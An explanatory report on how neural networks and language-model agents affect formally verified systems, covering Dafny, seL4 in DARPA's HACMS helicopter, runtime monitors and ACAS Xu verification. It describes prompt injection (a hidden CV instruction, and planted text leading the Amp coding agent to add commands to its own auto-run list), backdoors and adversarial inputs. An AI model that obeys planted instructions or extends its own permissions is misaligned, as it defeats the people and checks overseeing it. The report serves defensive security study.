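# Learned components and AI agents as attack surface in formally verified systems

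## What a software proof guarantees, and what learned components lack

Formal verification means proving, with a computer checking each step, that a program or model meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do, on every input the proof covers. Testing checks only the inputs it tries, whereas a proof covers every input in its scope, including unusual ones an attacker might look for. Engineers have verified compilers, cryptographic protocols and small operating-system kernels. Such software now increasingly runs alongside learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as neural networks that read camera images or language models that operate other programs. Most learned components have no comparable specification, and whoever supplies their input can sometimes steer what they do. The security question is whether adding them undoes the guarantees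 the proofs provide.

### A small proof

Take a program that keeps seven daily temperatures in an array, a row of memory cells numbered 0 to 6. In a language such as C, a request for cell 7 does not necessarily fail. The program may return whatever happens to lie next in memory, which might be a password. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, does not accept a function that could do this. The University of Maryland's *A First Taste of Dafny*, a set of lecture notes, opens its treatment of proof with much the same case. A bare function that returns cell k of an array fails to verify, because k might be out of range. The programmer can add a check inside the function, or put a condition on whoever calls it:

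```
method Read(table: array<int>, k: int) returns (value: int)
  requires 0 <= k < table.Length
  ensures value == table[k]
{
  value := table[k];
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, and Dafny requires a proof of it wherever the program calls the function. The `ensures` line is a postcondition, which the function's body must establish when the precondition holds. Dafny can prove a function this short automatically, but for loops the programmer usually has to supply invariants, which are statements that stay true on every pass. The Maryland notes include a search through an array for a given number, where the proof needs two invariants: the current position never exceeds the array's length, and no cell already passed holds the number. With these, Dafny verifies the search for arrays of any length and content. The notes describe the result as certain "with respect to its specification".

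A proof shows only that code satisfies its annotations. The official Dafny guide illustrates this with an absolute value function. If the programmer specifies only that the result is never negative, the proof succeeds, but it would also succeed for a function that always returns 0. The burden shifts from writing correct code to writing correct annotations, which are shorter but still written by a person.

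*Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the general form of a verification claim as M ⊨ P, which means that M, a program or an abstract model of a system, satisfies the property P. For a system that interacts with its surroundings, the claim becomes E, M ⊨ P, where E states the assumptions about the environment. If M is a controller, E may be a model of the physical system it controls, and P is then a closed-loop property, meaning a property of the two together over time. An example is "the heater and the room never exceed 25 degrees", which cannot be verified by inspecting the heater alone. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verification tool as taking E, M and P as inputs and returning yes or no. If the answer is no, the tool typically also supplies a counterexample, a run of the system that violates P.

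### What the proof removes and what it leaves

The verified temperature function cannot leak neighbouring memory. The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory-safety bugs of this sort. Proofs can also rule out violations of a specification that involve no memory error, such as a login routine admitting the wrong person. Attempting a proof sometimes exposes a flaw. Formal analysis of a draft of TLS 1.3, a protocol for encrypting internet connections, helped find an attack that let an adversary impersonate a client.

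The proof does not cover what it takes as given, which the essay lists as the specification, the proof checker, the hardware and the physical environment. A 2024 paper that the essay cites found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon Web Services. A correct program can also fail because of a faulty memory chip or a false assumption in E, such as the assumption that no other program writes to the same memory.

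A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a security property to hold. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. "Trusted" here means that the property fails if the part fails, whether or not the part deserves confidence. A verified kernel such as seL4 is valuable because so much else depends on it.

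A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can supply input that might change what the system does. NIST's definition also includes points where an attacker can extract data. If visitors to a website can choose k in the temperature program, then k is part of the program's attack surface. The proof closes that point to one class of attack, but the point remains part of the attack surface because a visitor can still type 7. From here on, "closed" has this limited sense.

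### Learned components and how attackers steer them

A neural network is a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the formula's outputs match a set of examples. A network trained on thousands of labeled pictures of handwritten digits will label most new pictures correctly. No programmer wrote a rule for what makes a 7, and nobody can find one by inspecting the network.

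An adversarial input is an input altered, often slightly, so that a neural network gives a wrong output. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's survey of attacks on learned systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes researchers who put black and white stickers on road signs, causing a classifier to misread signs that people could still recognise. Attackers don't need access to the network's internals, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Actual attackers often use cruder methods. Of 4,600 samples that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain, researchers identified 100 as adversarial, and the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. Someone with access to the training process can instead plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. For example, a digit reader might work normally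 except when a small square appears in the corner of the picture, in which case it reads every digit as 0.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, or fragment of text. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling software tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails and summarize them in a text file. The user doesn't specify the steps. The model requests an email search, ordinary software runs it and returns the results, the model requests the messages themselves, and eventually it requests a write to disk.

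Prompt injection is text planted in material that a language model reads, which the model then follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a hypothetical recruiter whose system scores CVs against a job's requirements. Without accessing the recruiter's computer, one candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the system to approve the application, and it does.

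The title refers to an older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the database behind it. Programmers can fix the underlying flaw because databases accept queries that treat the user's text only as data. A language model has no such separation between commands and data. It receives one stream of tokens and predicts the next, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Christodorescu and colleagues add that users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds along the way. For example, an agent asked to summarise a bug report may find that the report depends on another one, and sensibly read both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

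### Three meanings of "unverifiable"

Calling a learned component unverifiable can mean that nobody can write the specification, that a proof would take too many resources, or that the component lacks the property to be proved. These claims need to be distinguished because the cases test them separately.

**The missing specification.** In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?", taking up a point from earlier work on driver assistance. Rules capture human categories such as "pedestrian" only in part, so developers also need examples. Training examples are not a specification, because they cover finitely many cases and may not be representative, whereas a specification constrains a possibly infinite set. Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much of the verification and testing in ISO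 26262, the car industry's safety standard, still applies to learned components, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply, by weight. With a specification but a component whose workings people cannot interpret, 97% of the testing still applies but only 26% of the verification. Each estimate assumes only one of these problems, but a neural network that detects pedestrians has both.

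Researchers have proposed three ways around this, each with a limitation. In *CAMUS* (2019), Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues propose stating the property over every scene that a driving simulator could generate, since the simulator already holds a description of where the pedestrians are. The proof is then only as good as the simulator. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second network, trained to recognise stop signs, as the definition of a stop sign. That makes the statement precise, but the specification is now itself a learned component with its own errors. Seshia and colleagues prefer to specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle, requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. This is much easier to write down and makes no reference to machine learning, but it moves some of the difficulty from the property P to the environment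 model E, which the proof still needs. They concede that for a car in city traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables.

**Impractical proofs.** Here the property is clear and may be true, but checking it takes too long. A network verifier is a tool that tries to prove a property of a neural network for all inputs in a given set. Many networks consist of units that pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Each unit therefore has two modes, and n units can combine in up to 2ⁿ ways, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 units. Exact verifiers skip most of these combinations, but sometimes too many remain to check. Other verifiers run faster by using a looser approximation, but sometimes fail to prove a true statement. Both kinds are meant to be sound, meaning that whatever they declare proved is true, but networks built to expose errors in verifiers have shown that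 real tools can fall short of this. Vassilev and colleagues think formal methods could provide much-needed guarantees for neural networks, but want more research before these methods can handle today's large models at acceptable cost.

Some properties we might want to prove about a learned component are false. Suppose the specification requires a classifier f to give the same answer for every picture close to a given picture x, so that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within a distance ε of x. One adversarial input within that distance makes the statement false, and is the counterexample a verifier would return. Likewise, "this model never obeys an instruction planted in a document" is false of any model that has done so once, and many prompt injections have succeeded in trials. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical results implying that fully robust systems may be mathematically impossible without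 additional assumptions.

Confusing a missing proof, a false property and a missing specification leads to bad plans. A faster prover, or an AI that writes proofs, helps when the property is true but unproved. If the property is false, these tools can only find a counterexample sooner, and the remedy is to retrain the component, weaken the property or stop relying on the component. More computing power doesn't help verify a pedestrian detector that has no written specification.

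### A probabilistic part inside the trusted computing base

Christodorescu and colleagues base an argument about system design on these difficulties. Classical security rests on a small base of deterministic parts, such as the no-execute bit, a hardware marker on a region of memory that stops the processor from running its contents as code. In many agents, only the model's own judgement prevents a planted instruction from causing a harmful action. The model therefore enforces the security policy and is part of the trusted computing base. But training a model "never" to do something produces only a tendency, whose strength varies with the input and the context. They compare relying on this to building memory protection on a no-execute bit that works only some of the time.

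They give three reasons why this undermines security. A monitor that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still allows 1%, which an attacker can exploit. Nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. And because models compute in continuous spaces, attackers can use optimisation to search efficiently for innocent-looking inputs that cause a violation. They judge that building provable defences on such models is challenging and "perhaps impossible".

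The reasons are not equally good. A guarantee can tolerate some chance of failure. Cryptography, for example, accepts that someone might guess a key, because the probability is known and extremely small. But if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts will succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Attackers can also mount an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, and then the 99% measured on ordinary inputs means very little. This seems to be the core of the argument, and it would hold even if the model always gave the same answer to the same text. The claim about proof conflates the three meanings separated above. As for continuous spaces, Vassilev and colleagues list the discreteness of text as a main difficulty in crafting adversarial examples in language, so results from images do not automatically carry over.

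The premise is also open to dispute, because designers can choose where to put the model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues for a small base without language models, so that even a fully compromised planner cannot produce a privileged effect unchecked. *APPA* (2026) also keeps the model outside the base. These designs use a policy check, which is ordinary code that permits or refuses each action an agent requests, according to written rules. If the rule is "no email to outside addresses" and the code enforces it correctly, an attacker who deceives the model still cannot make it send email to those addresses.

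Whether the model is outside the base depends on the property, however. A user who relies on the summary in the text file being accurate is trusting the model, whatever the rules about email. The rules themselves can also depend on a model. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) lists language models and heuristic classifiers as outside the base, yet allows that some policies may depend on a classifier's decision about how sensitive a document is. If the property is that confidential documents stay inside, a classifier that misses one breaks it, so the classifier belongs to the base by NIST's functional definition. *AgentKernel* (2026) explicitly includes two classifiers built on language models in its base, one that filters content on its way to the agent and one that validates actions. Their resistance to attack has not yet been characterised.

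### Reopened or new?

A neural network could choose k for the temperature function by reading a handwritten number. If the function relies on its precondition, somebody must now prove that the network never outputs a number outside 0 to 6. If the programmer adds a check to the function instead, memory stays safe with any network, even one that an attacker has fooled. But the attacker can still make the network read a 1 as a 4, and the program will then return the wrong day's temperature. The network has therefore added a new kind of attack surface, which no theorem covered.

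A proof of E, M ⊨ P guarantees P only while E holds, and a learned component with enough authority can also make E false. Christodorescu and colleagues collect eleven attacks, including one on the coding agent Amp. The weakness was that Amp had permission to edit its own settings file, and planted text led it to add commands to the list of those it could run automatically. Amp involved no verified software, but an agent with similar power over a verified system could replace the proved program with an unproved one. The theorem would still be true of the original program, but the new one could contain the errors the proof had excluded.

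For each case, we need to determine whether the learned component reopens attack surface that a proof had closed, or adds a new kind while the old stays closed. An attack counts as reopening the old surface only if it breaks the proved property or an assumption the proof relied on. If an attack causes harm that no specification covered, the attack surface is new.

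## The Unmanned Little Bird: a helicopter with a verified kernel

The published accounts of this helicopter mention no learned component. The case comes first because it is strong evidence of which attacks proofs can prevent in a real vehicle, and because a learned component would start to matter in whatever those proofs don't cover.

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself, though it carries a safety pilot during tests. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used it in a research programme on vehicles that can withstand cyberattacks, called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). DARPA hired a red team, professional testers who try to break into a system to expose its weaknesses. In 2013 the team took over the original helicopter and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*,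 an article by developers of the seL4 kernel. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* reports that the takeover succeeded within an hour, through configuration and memory errors involving third-party components. According to DARPA's *HACMS* case study, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the aircraft was immune.

The helicopter has two main computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and flies the aircraft, while the mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs payloads such as a camera. The mission computer originally ran a single application on Linux, written in 87,000 lines of C++. Anyone who broke into one part of the application could reach the rest, and the red team then reached the flight computer from there.

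### Rebuilding the mission computer

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. seL4 is a microkernel, which leaves out everything that can run elsewhere, so it is only about 10,000 lines of C. Drivers, file systems and applications run outside it as separate components. The kernel isolates these components from each other except where a system designer has opened a channel between them.

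Boeing's engineers, who did most of the rebuilding, first moved the whole old system, including Linux, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. A virtual machine is software that imitates a computer, so that an operating system can run inside it. This step added no security, because all the old software still ran together in one virtual machine. The engineers then split the software across several virtual machines with narrow channels between them, and rewrote the most critical parts as small components in Ivory, a programming language that rules out memory errors. The camera software stayed on Linux in its own virtual machine and still had its vulnerabilities.

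*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains the design using the programme's smaller test vehicle, a quadcopter with the same general layout. The camera drivers, the payload software and a WiFi link share one Linux virtual machine, and the designers assume that an attacker may control all of it. One trusted component handles cryptography. The mission computer has to satisfy four properties:

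| Required property | How the layout secures it |
|---|---|
| Only authenticated commands from the ground station reach the flight computer | Every message to the flight computer passes through the cryptography component, which checks it |
| Cryptographic keys do not leak | Only the cryptography component can read the memory that holds them |
| The flight computer receives no additional messages | No other component has a channel to the driver for the flight computer's network |
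| Untrusted payload software cannot influence the flight | The virtual machine can only pass data to the cryptography component, which sends it to the ground |

The argument depends on the kernel keeping the components apart. It assumes that the cryptography is strong and that the trusted component works correctly. It does not cover radio jamming, which no software on the aircraft can prevent.

### Authority confinement and integrity

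On seL4, a component can act on an object, such as a region of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a capability for that object. A capability combines a reference to the object with the operations the component may perform on it. The kernel stores the capabilities itself, so components cannot forge them. An access-control policy summarises what each component may do. For example, it may allow the virtual machine to send messages to the cryptography component and nothing more.

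Two theorems connect this policy to the kernel's behaviour. **Authority confinement** means that no component gains more authority than the policy gives it, however long the system runs. If the policy doesn't let the camera software write to the cryptography component's memory, no sequence of requests to the kernel can obtain that permission. **Integrity** means that whatever a component does, it can change only the data that the policy allows it to change. The camera software can wreck its own virtual machine and, by sending a message, alter the receiver's message buffer and wake the receiver up, but it can alter nothing else. A further theorem, confidentiality, similarly limits what a component can learn.

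These theorems cover every program that could run inside a component, including one written by an attacker. The guarantee holds even if nobody has specified or read the camera software. This makes isolation attractive for learned components, because the theorems already cover a neural network running in a virtual machine.

The theorems describe the kernel's specification, and a separate proof shows that the C code behaves as specified. For some processors, another proof extends this to the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) puts the original proof of the C code at 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Proof effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, which helps explain why the engineers isolated Linux, with its tens of millions of lines,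 instead of verifying it. Heiser describes the proof as taking the kernel out of the trusted computing base, but the kernel is still part of that base under NIST's definition.

A correct kernel can still enforce the wrong policy. A system like this contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one misplaced capability could open an unintended channel. The developers therefore built a tool that generates the configuration from the design and proves that the two match. They also proved that a precise model of the program that sets up this configuration at startup is correct, but they have not yet proved this for the program's code.

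Accounts of the programme differ on how much was proved above this level. Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, writes that the researchers proved system-wide security properties, including protection against malformed or unauthenticated messages. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the link between the kernel theorems and the security of the whole system as informal. The two accounts are compatible if the system-wide proofs concern a model of the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues used a tool that proves properties of such a model, assuming that each component satisfies its contract, a statement of what it requires and guarantees. The lowest-level components must then be shown separately to satisfy their contracts, by proof or just by testing.

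Heiser also lists the current limits of the kernel proofs. They cover only single-core configurations. They assume that the hardware works as documented, but an attacker can sometimes make it misbehave. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, the attacker accesses memory so intensively that neighbouring cells change value. The proofs also don't exclude timing channels, which leak secrets from one component to another through how long operations take. A newer version of seL4 can also limit each component's processor time, so that a busy program cannot take the time a control loop needs. That version is unverified, and Heiser expects its proof in 2027. By contrast, the proofs of integrity and confidentiality now extend to 64-bit Arm processors, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026).

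### The attack in flight

DARPA gave the red team six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter. The team had the source code and design documents. When it failed to break in from outside, it received full administrator access to the camera's virtual machine, to simulate an attacker who had already broken in. The team still could not escape the virtual machine or disrupt anything else.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission near Mesa, Arizona, while under attack from two sources. An infected USB device, plugged into the socket normally used for data logging, carried a virus meant to spread to other mission software and disable the camera. Rogue camera software, representing a compromised supplier, tried to change the aircraft's waypoints and send it into simulated restricted airspace. The attacks succeeded against some subsystems, but the helicopter stayed on course and the safety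 pilot never touched the controls.

The camera attack illustrates the integrity theorem. The rogue software had full control of its virtual machine, but it could not have rewritten the waypoints, whatever code it ran, because it had no capability that allowed it.

A red team's failure is weaker evidence than a proof, since better attackers or more time might have succeeded. But these attackers knew the design and started from inside the system, which is a harder test than most systems face. They reported no memory corruption and no breach of isolation in the verified components they assessed, and concluded that the vehicles resisted "most forms of attack". The helicopter's flight computer still ran a commercial operating system without a formal proof. The project team accepted this because the mission computer separated it from the outside world, so the flight computer's safety depended on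 what the mission computer let through.

### A permitted message can be false

According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the approach is limited to properties that the architecture can enforce with at most a few small trusted components, and its returns are likely to diminish when a property depends on too many components or on ones that are too large. Isolation controls which messages can arrive and where they come from, but not whether their contents are true.

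The helicopter already faced a mild form of this problem. In the article's simplified account of its design, camera software that helps with navigation sends data to the mission manager, which directs the mission. According to the article, the worst an attacker who controls the camera's virtual machine could do is send incorrect data. The mission manager validates what it receives. The quadcopter's camera software drew boxes around objects of a chosen colour, but it sent the results to the ground station and didn't steer the quadcopter.

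The HACMS publications do not examine flight control that acts on a neural network's output, so the following example is an inference from the theorems. Suppose a network reads camera images and reports the position of a landing pad to flight control, and an attacker alters the scene so that the reported position is wrong by 30 metres. The message would still come from the right component, in the right format, over a channel that the designers opened on purpose. The helicopter would land in the wrong place even though every theorem about seL4 still held. Encrypting or authenticating the message would not help, because neither checks whether the position is correct.

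This attack surface is new by the test set out earlier. The attacker has broken neither a kernel theorem nor an assumption behind it. But the fourth property in the table no longer holds, because payload software can now influence the flight. The designers gave up that property when they opened the channel. The network is now part of the trusted computing base for safe flight, but not for keeping the keys secret.

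Checking the network's output can recover some of this loss. The mission manager could reject a position that is outside the mission area or would require an impossible speed. Rejecting a plausible but false position requires either a second source of information, such as another sensor, or a fallback controller that takes over when the readings look unsafe. The remaining potential for damage depends mainly on how the output is used. A false position on a pilot's display is less dangerous than one that steers the aircraft directly.

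Isolation would still greatly limit an attacker who fooled or fully controlled the network. The attacker could not read the cryptographic keys or rewrite the flight software. The network also could not extend its own authority the way the coding agent Amp did, by editing its list of permitted commands. The seL4 kernel holds the equivalent of that list, and authority confinement prevents a component from adding to it.

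Neural networks often run on accelerators, chips that may read and write memory directly without going through the kernel. Designers can restrict this with an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory a device can reach. If they leave it out or misconfigure it, an attacker who controls the accelerator could write to memory that the policy forbids it to access. That would break an assumption behind the proof and reopen the old attack surface. Any other device with direct access to memory, such as a network card, poses the same risk.

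### Well-formed commands that cause harm

A valid message can be unsafe even in a system without a neural network. Cofer and colleagues assume that an authorised user may issue any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, because they thought it would be a mistake to decide in advance what a legitimate military user may do. Their security requirements therefore focus on whether a command is well-formed and comes from an authorised user. They acknowledge that there is no straightforward defence if an attacker takes over that user's identity.

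Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, criticise HACMS on this point. Their example is a command to open a drone's parachute during a climb, which is valid under the communication protocol but can endanger the aircraft. Their design keeps the isolation and adds a runtime monitor, a program that checks each command against written rules before flight control receives it. The rules can take the aircraft's state into account, for example by forbidding the parachute during a climb. Without isolation, an attacker who had compromised the drone's networking software could route commands around the monitor.

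They tested the design in simulation with two widely used autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. The monitor detected all three kinds of harmful command they tried, but this result is limited because they had worked out rules against those three kinds. The average delay per message rose from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds with ArduPilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 with PX4. Most of the increase came from the isolation, not the monitor. The simulated aircraft remained controllable.

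Amorim and colleagues concede that such rules can block useful actions. A skilled operator, for example, might open the parachute outside its normal conditions to avoid a head-on crash. This supports the HACMS decision to leave a human commander unrestricted. It is a much weaker reason to leave a neural network unrestricted, because designers can decide exactly which commands the network needs and have a monitor block the rest. But the monitor can only enforce rules that somebody can write down, such as "no parachute while climbing". It can't check that the landing pad is where the network reports it unless it has its own way of finding the pad.

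### Learned components on seL4 today

Google's *Announcing KataOS and Sparrow* (2022) introduced an seL4-based operating system for small devices that run machine-learning applications, and claimed it was "logically impossible" for applications to breach the kernel's protections. *CantripOS*, a later slide deck by Tate-Gans, Leffler and Yick, describes Sparrow's operating system in more detail. One component loads models onto an accelerator, schedules them and returns their results. Untrusted applications run in isolation and can ask for a model to run once or at regular intervals. But the kernel was a modified copy of seL4 from mid-2021, which the slides mark as "Not verified (yet)". The seL4 theorems were proved about different code, so they did not establish the 2022 claim for this system.

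Even unmodified seL4 is verified only in certain configurations. In a talk listed in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025), Gerwin Klein reports that the share of supported Arm platforms with a verified kernel had risen from 13% to 90% in a year. Whether a system described as "running on seL4" has a verified kernel therefore depends on which version it runs and on which platform.

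*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a system that uses the kernel to isolate language-model agents, with each agent and each tool in its own component. Capabilities determine which tools an agent can call and which other agents it can hand work to. Because the designers fix this arrangement in advance, they can analyse the authority of a whole team of agents from the same specification that the kernel enforces. The paper argues that while nobody can yet make agents trustworthy, "we can stop having to trust them". That is true of the agents' authority, but an agent that receives a false summary over a permitted channel still has to decide whether to believe it.

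There is less published evidence for aircraft. Collins Aerospace ran its RapidEdge mission software, which coordinates several drones, unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a mission in a simulation that included the real hardware, but the published summary does not mention a learned component. The German Aerospace Center, motivated by machine learning in aviation, has built a way for programs on seL4 to share reconfigurable accelerators. The company Deep Computing ported seL4 to a chip designed for AI, but reports only that the kernel started and passed standard tests with a timer test disabled.

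*A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) describes a module that lets a neural network fly a drone within the PX4 autopilot, but the system does not run on seL4. None of these projects documents a neural network steering an aircraft on a verified configuration of seL4, so the landing-pad attack remains hypothetical.

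## ACAS Xu: neural networks in place of a collision-avoidance table

Isolation can guarantee that a neural network's message reaches flight control intact, but not that acting on it is safe. Researchers have tried to prove that the network's outputs are safe in one aircraft system, ACAS Xu. It is the version for unmanned aircraft of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration. ACAS Xu tracks a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and advises its own aircraft, the ownship, whether to turn. It chooses its advice using a large table. A research prototype replaced the table with small neural networks, which have since become a standard test case for network verifiers.

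### From a table to 45 networks

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes both the table and the neural networks that replace it. To build the table, engineers model an encounter as a sequence of states, in which each action can lead to several next states, each with some probability. A computer then scores every possible advisory in each state offline, taking into account everything that might follow. In flight, the system looks up the nearest state in the table and issues the advisory with the best score.

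Seven values describe a state: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the ownship's, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Cutting it to about 120 million states brought it down to just over 2 gigabytes, still far more than the roughly 120 megabytes that would suit older certified aircraft computers. Julian and his co-authors trained a network to imitate the table in 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the reduced table's size. The best two advisories often have similar scores, so a small error can change which one the network recommends. The training therefore penalised errors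 more heavily when they lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's.

One large network took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup, so the designers divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network therefore has five inputs and five outputs, one score for each advisory. The networks that later researchers analysed each have six hidden layers of 50 units, for a total of 300 hidden units.

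In simulations of 10 million encounters, about 1,450 led to a near mid-air collision with the networks and 1,470 with the table. These rates are practically the same, but the networks and the table can give different advice. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the networks with ACAS Xu tables, state by state. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of the states where the tables give "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where the tables call for a turn. Some of the mismatch may arise because these tables, which hold about 450 million states in total, are probably not the version the networks learned from.

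### What earlier proofs covered

Formal analysis of ACAS X began before these networks existed. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out the positions and speeds from which an advisory is safe, and proved the result with a computer. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the main theorem in roughly this form:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

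L is a condition that holds when the current advisory is safe to follow from the current state. The part in square brackets is a loop, and the star means that it can run any number of times. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory, which must satisfy L, or leaves the old one in place, and then the aircraft accelerate and move. So if the encounter starts with a safe advisory and every new advisory satisfies L, the aircraft never collide. This is a closed-loop property with no time limit.

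The proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022). The proof covers advice to climb or descend and assumes that the intruder flies straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) later extended the approach to an intruder that makes its own decisions. The 45 networks give horizontal advice, which neither proof covers.

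The theorem also doesn't establish whether any real table's advisories pass the test. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reports that the earlier analysis showed the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe. The networks therefore started from a table that had not been verified. There was a verified standard for vertical advice, but a table could fail it as well as a network.

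### How Reluplex checks a network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a network verifier of the same name and tried it on the 45 networks. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies the function max(0, x), called a ReLU. Reluplex represents a unit by two variables, b for the sum and f for the result. The sums are linear equations, so the only difficult constraints are those of the form f = max(0, b). The verifier adds the permitted input range and the negation of the property to be proved, then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds for every input in the range.

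For example, suppose a toy network has one input x, two hidden units f₁ = max(0, x) and f₂ = max(0, −x), and the output y = f₁ + f₂. To prove that y is at most 1 whenever x is between −1 and 1, the verifier looks for an x in that range with y > 1. If x is positive or zero, then f₁ = x and f₂ = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, then f₁ = 0 and f₂ = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. Neither case contains an x with y > 1, so the property is proved.

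Each case is easy to solve because it contains only linear constraints, which the standard simplex method can handle. But 300 units could produce as many as 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex therefore delays dividing the problem into cases. It lets a unit's two variables be temporarily inconsistent, repairs them, and splits on that unit only after five repairs. Katz and his co-authors often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, the remaining ones could take only one mode.

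No such shortcut is likely to work for every network, because the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly, and an NP-complete problem is one to which every other problem in the class can be converted. A quick method for one would be a quick method for all of them, which most computer scientists consider impossible. The proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-complete: given clauses such as "A or B or not C", can some choice of true and false satisfy them all? A network can encode this, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not C" becomes 1 − C, and a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

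1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. With n clauses, the sum of these values reaches n only if all the clauses are true. So anyone who could quickly determine whether the network's output can reach n could also quickly solve the logic problem. Since the inputs may be fractions, the full proof adds units that force each input close to 0 or 1.

*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) found and repaired flaws in this proof. For example, the original argument that solutions can be checked quickly did not rule out inputs with impractically many digits. The paper also showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify.

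Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to test ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The third is that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network never gives "clear of conflict" the best score. They proved it for 42 networks in just under eight hours of computing. They ran out of time before deciding the seventh, that one network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large. The eighth was false, and the counterexample was an input on which a network disagreed with the table. They note that Reluplex's results are not strictly guaranteed because it uses rounded arithmetic.

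Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes these networks, with 186 combinations of network and property. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, while the competition allows 116 seconds per combination.

### A correct advisory can come too late

The third property has little to do with avoiding a collision. Its bounds place the intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and approaching almost head-on, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises.

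The property is still worth proving, because "clear of conflict" would be clearly wrong advice at that moment. But whether the aircraft collide depends on the advice given many seconds earlier. Each advisory changes the ownship's heading and therefore the network's next input, which can change the next advisory. A property that relates one input to one output therefore cannot show whether a sequence of advisories is safe. A wrong advisory may be harmless if the next one corrects it, and several advisories that each look reasonable may together lead to a collision.

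Single-output properties can also be hard to get right. Boniol and colleagues checked them on the tables. The fifth property requires a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Katz and colleagues had proved it for only one network, the one used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and no vertical separation remains. The corresponding table also satisfies it, but the tables for a previous weak or strong right turn do not. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the tables or such properties should count as the correct description of the system, a question that a proof can't answer.

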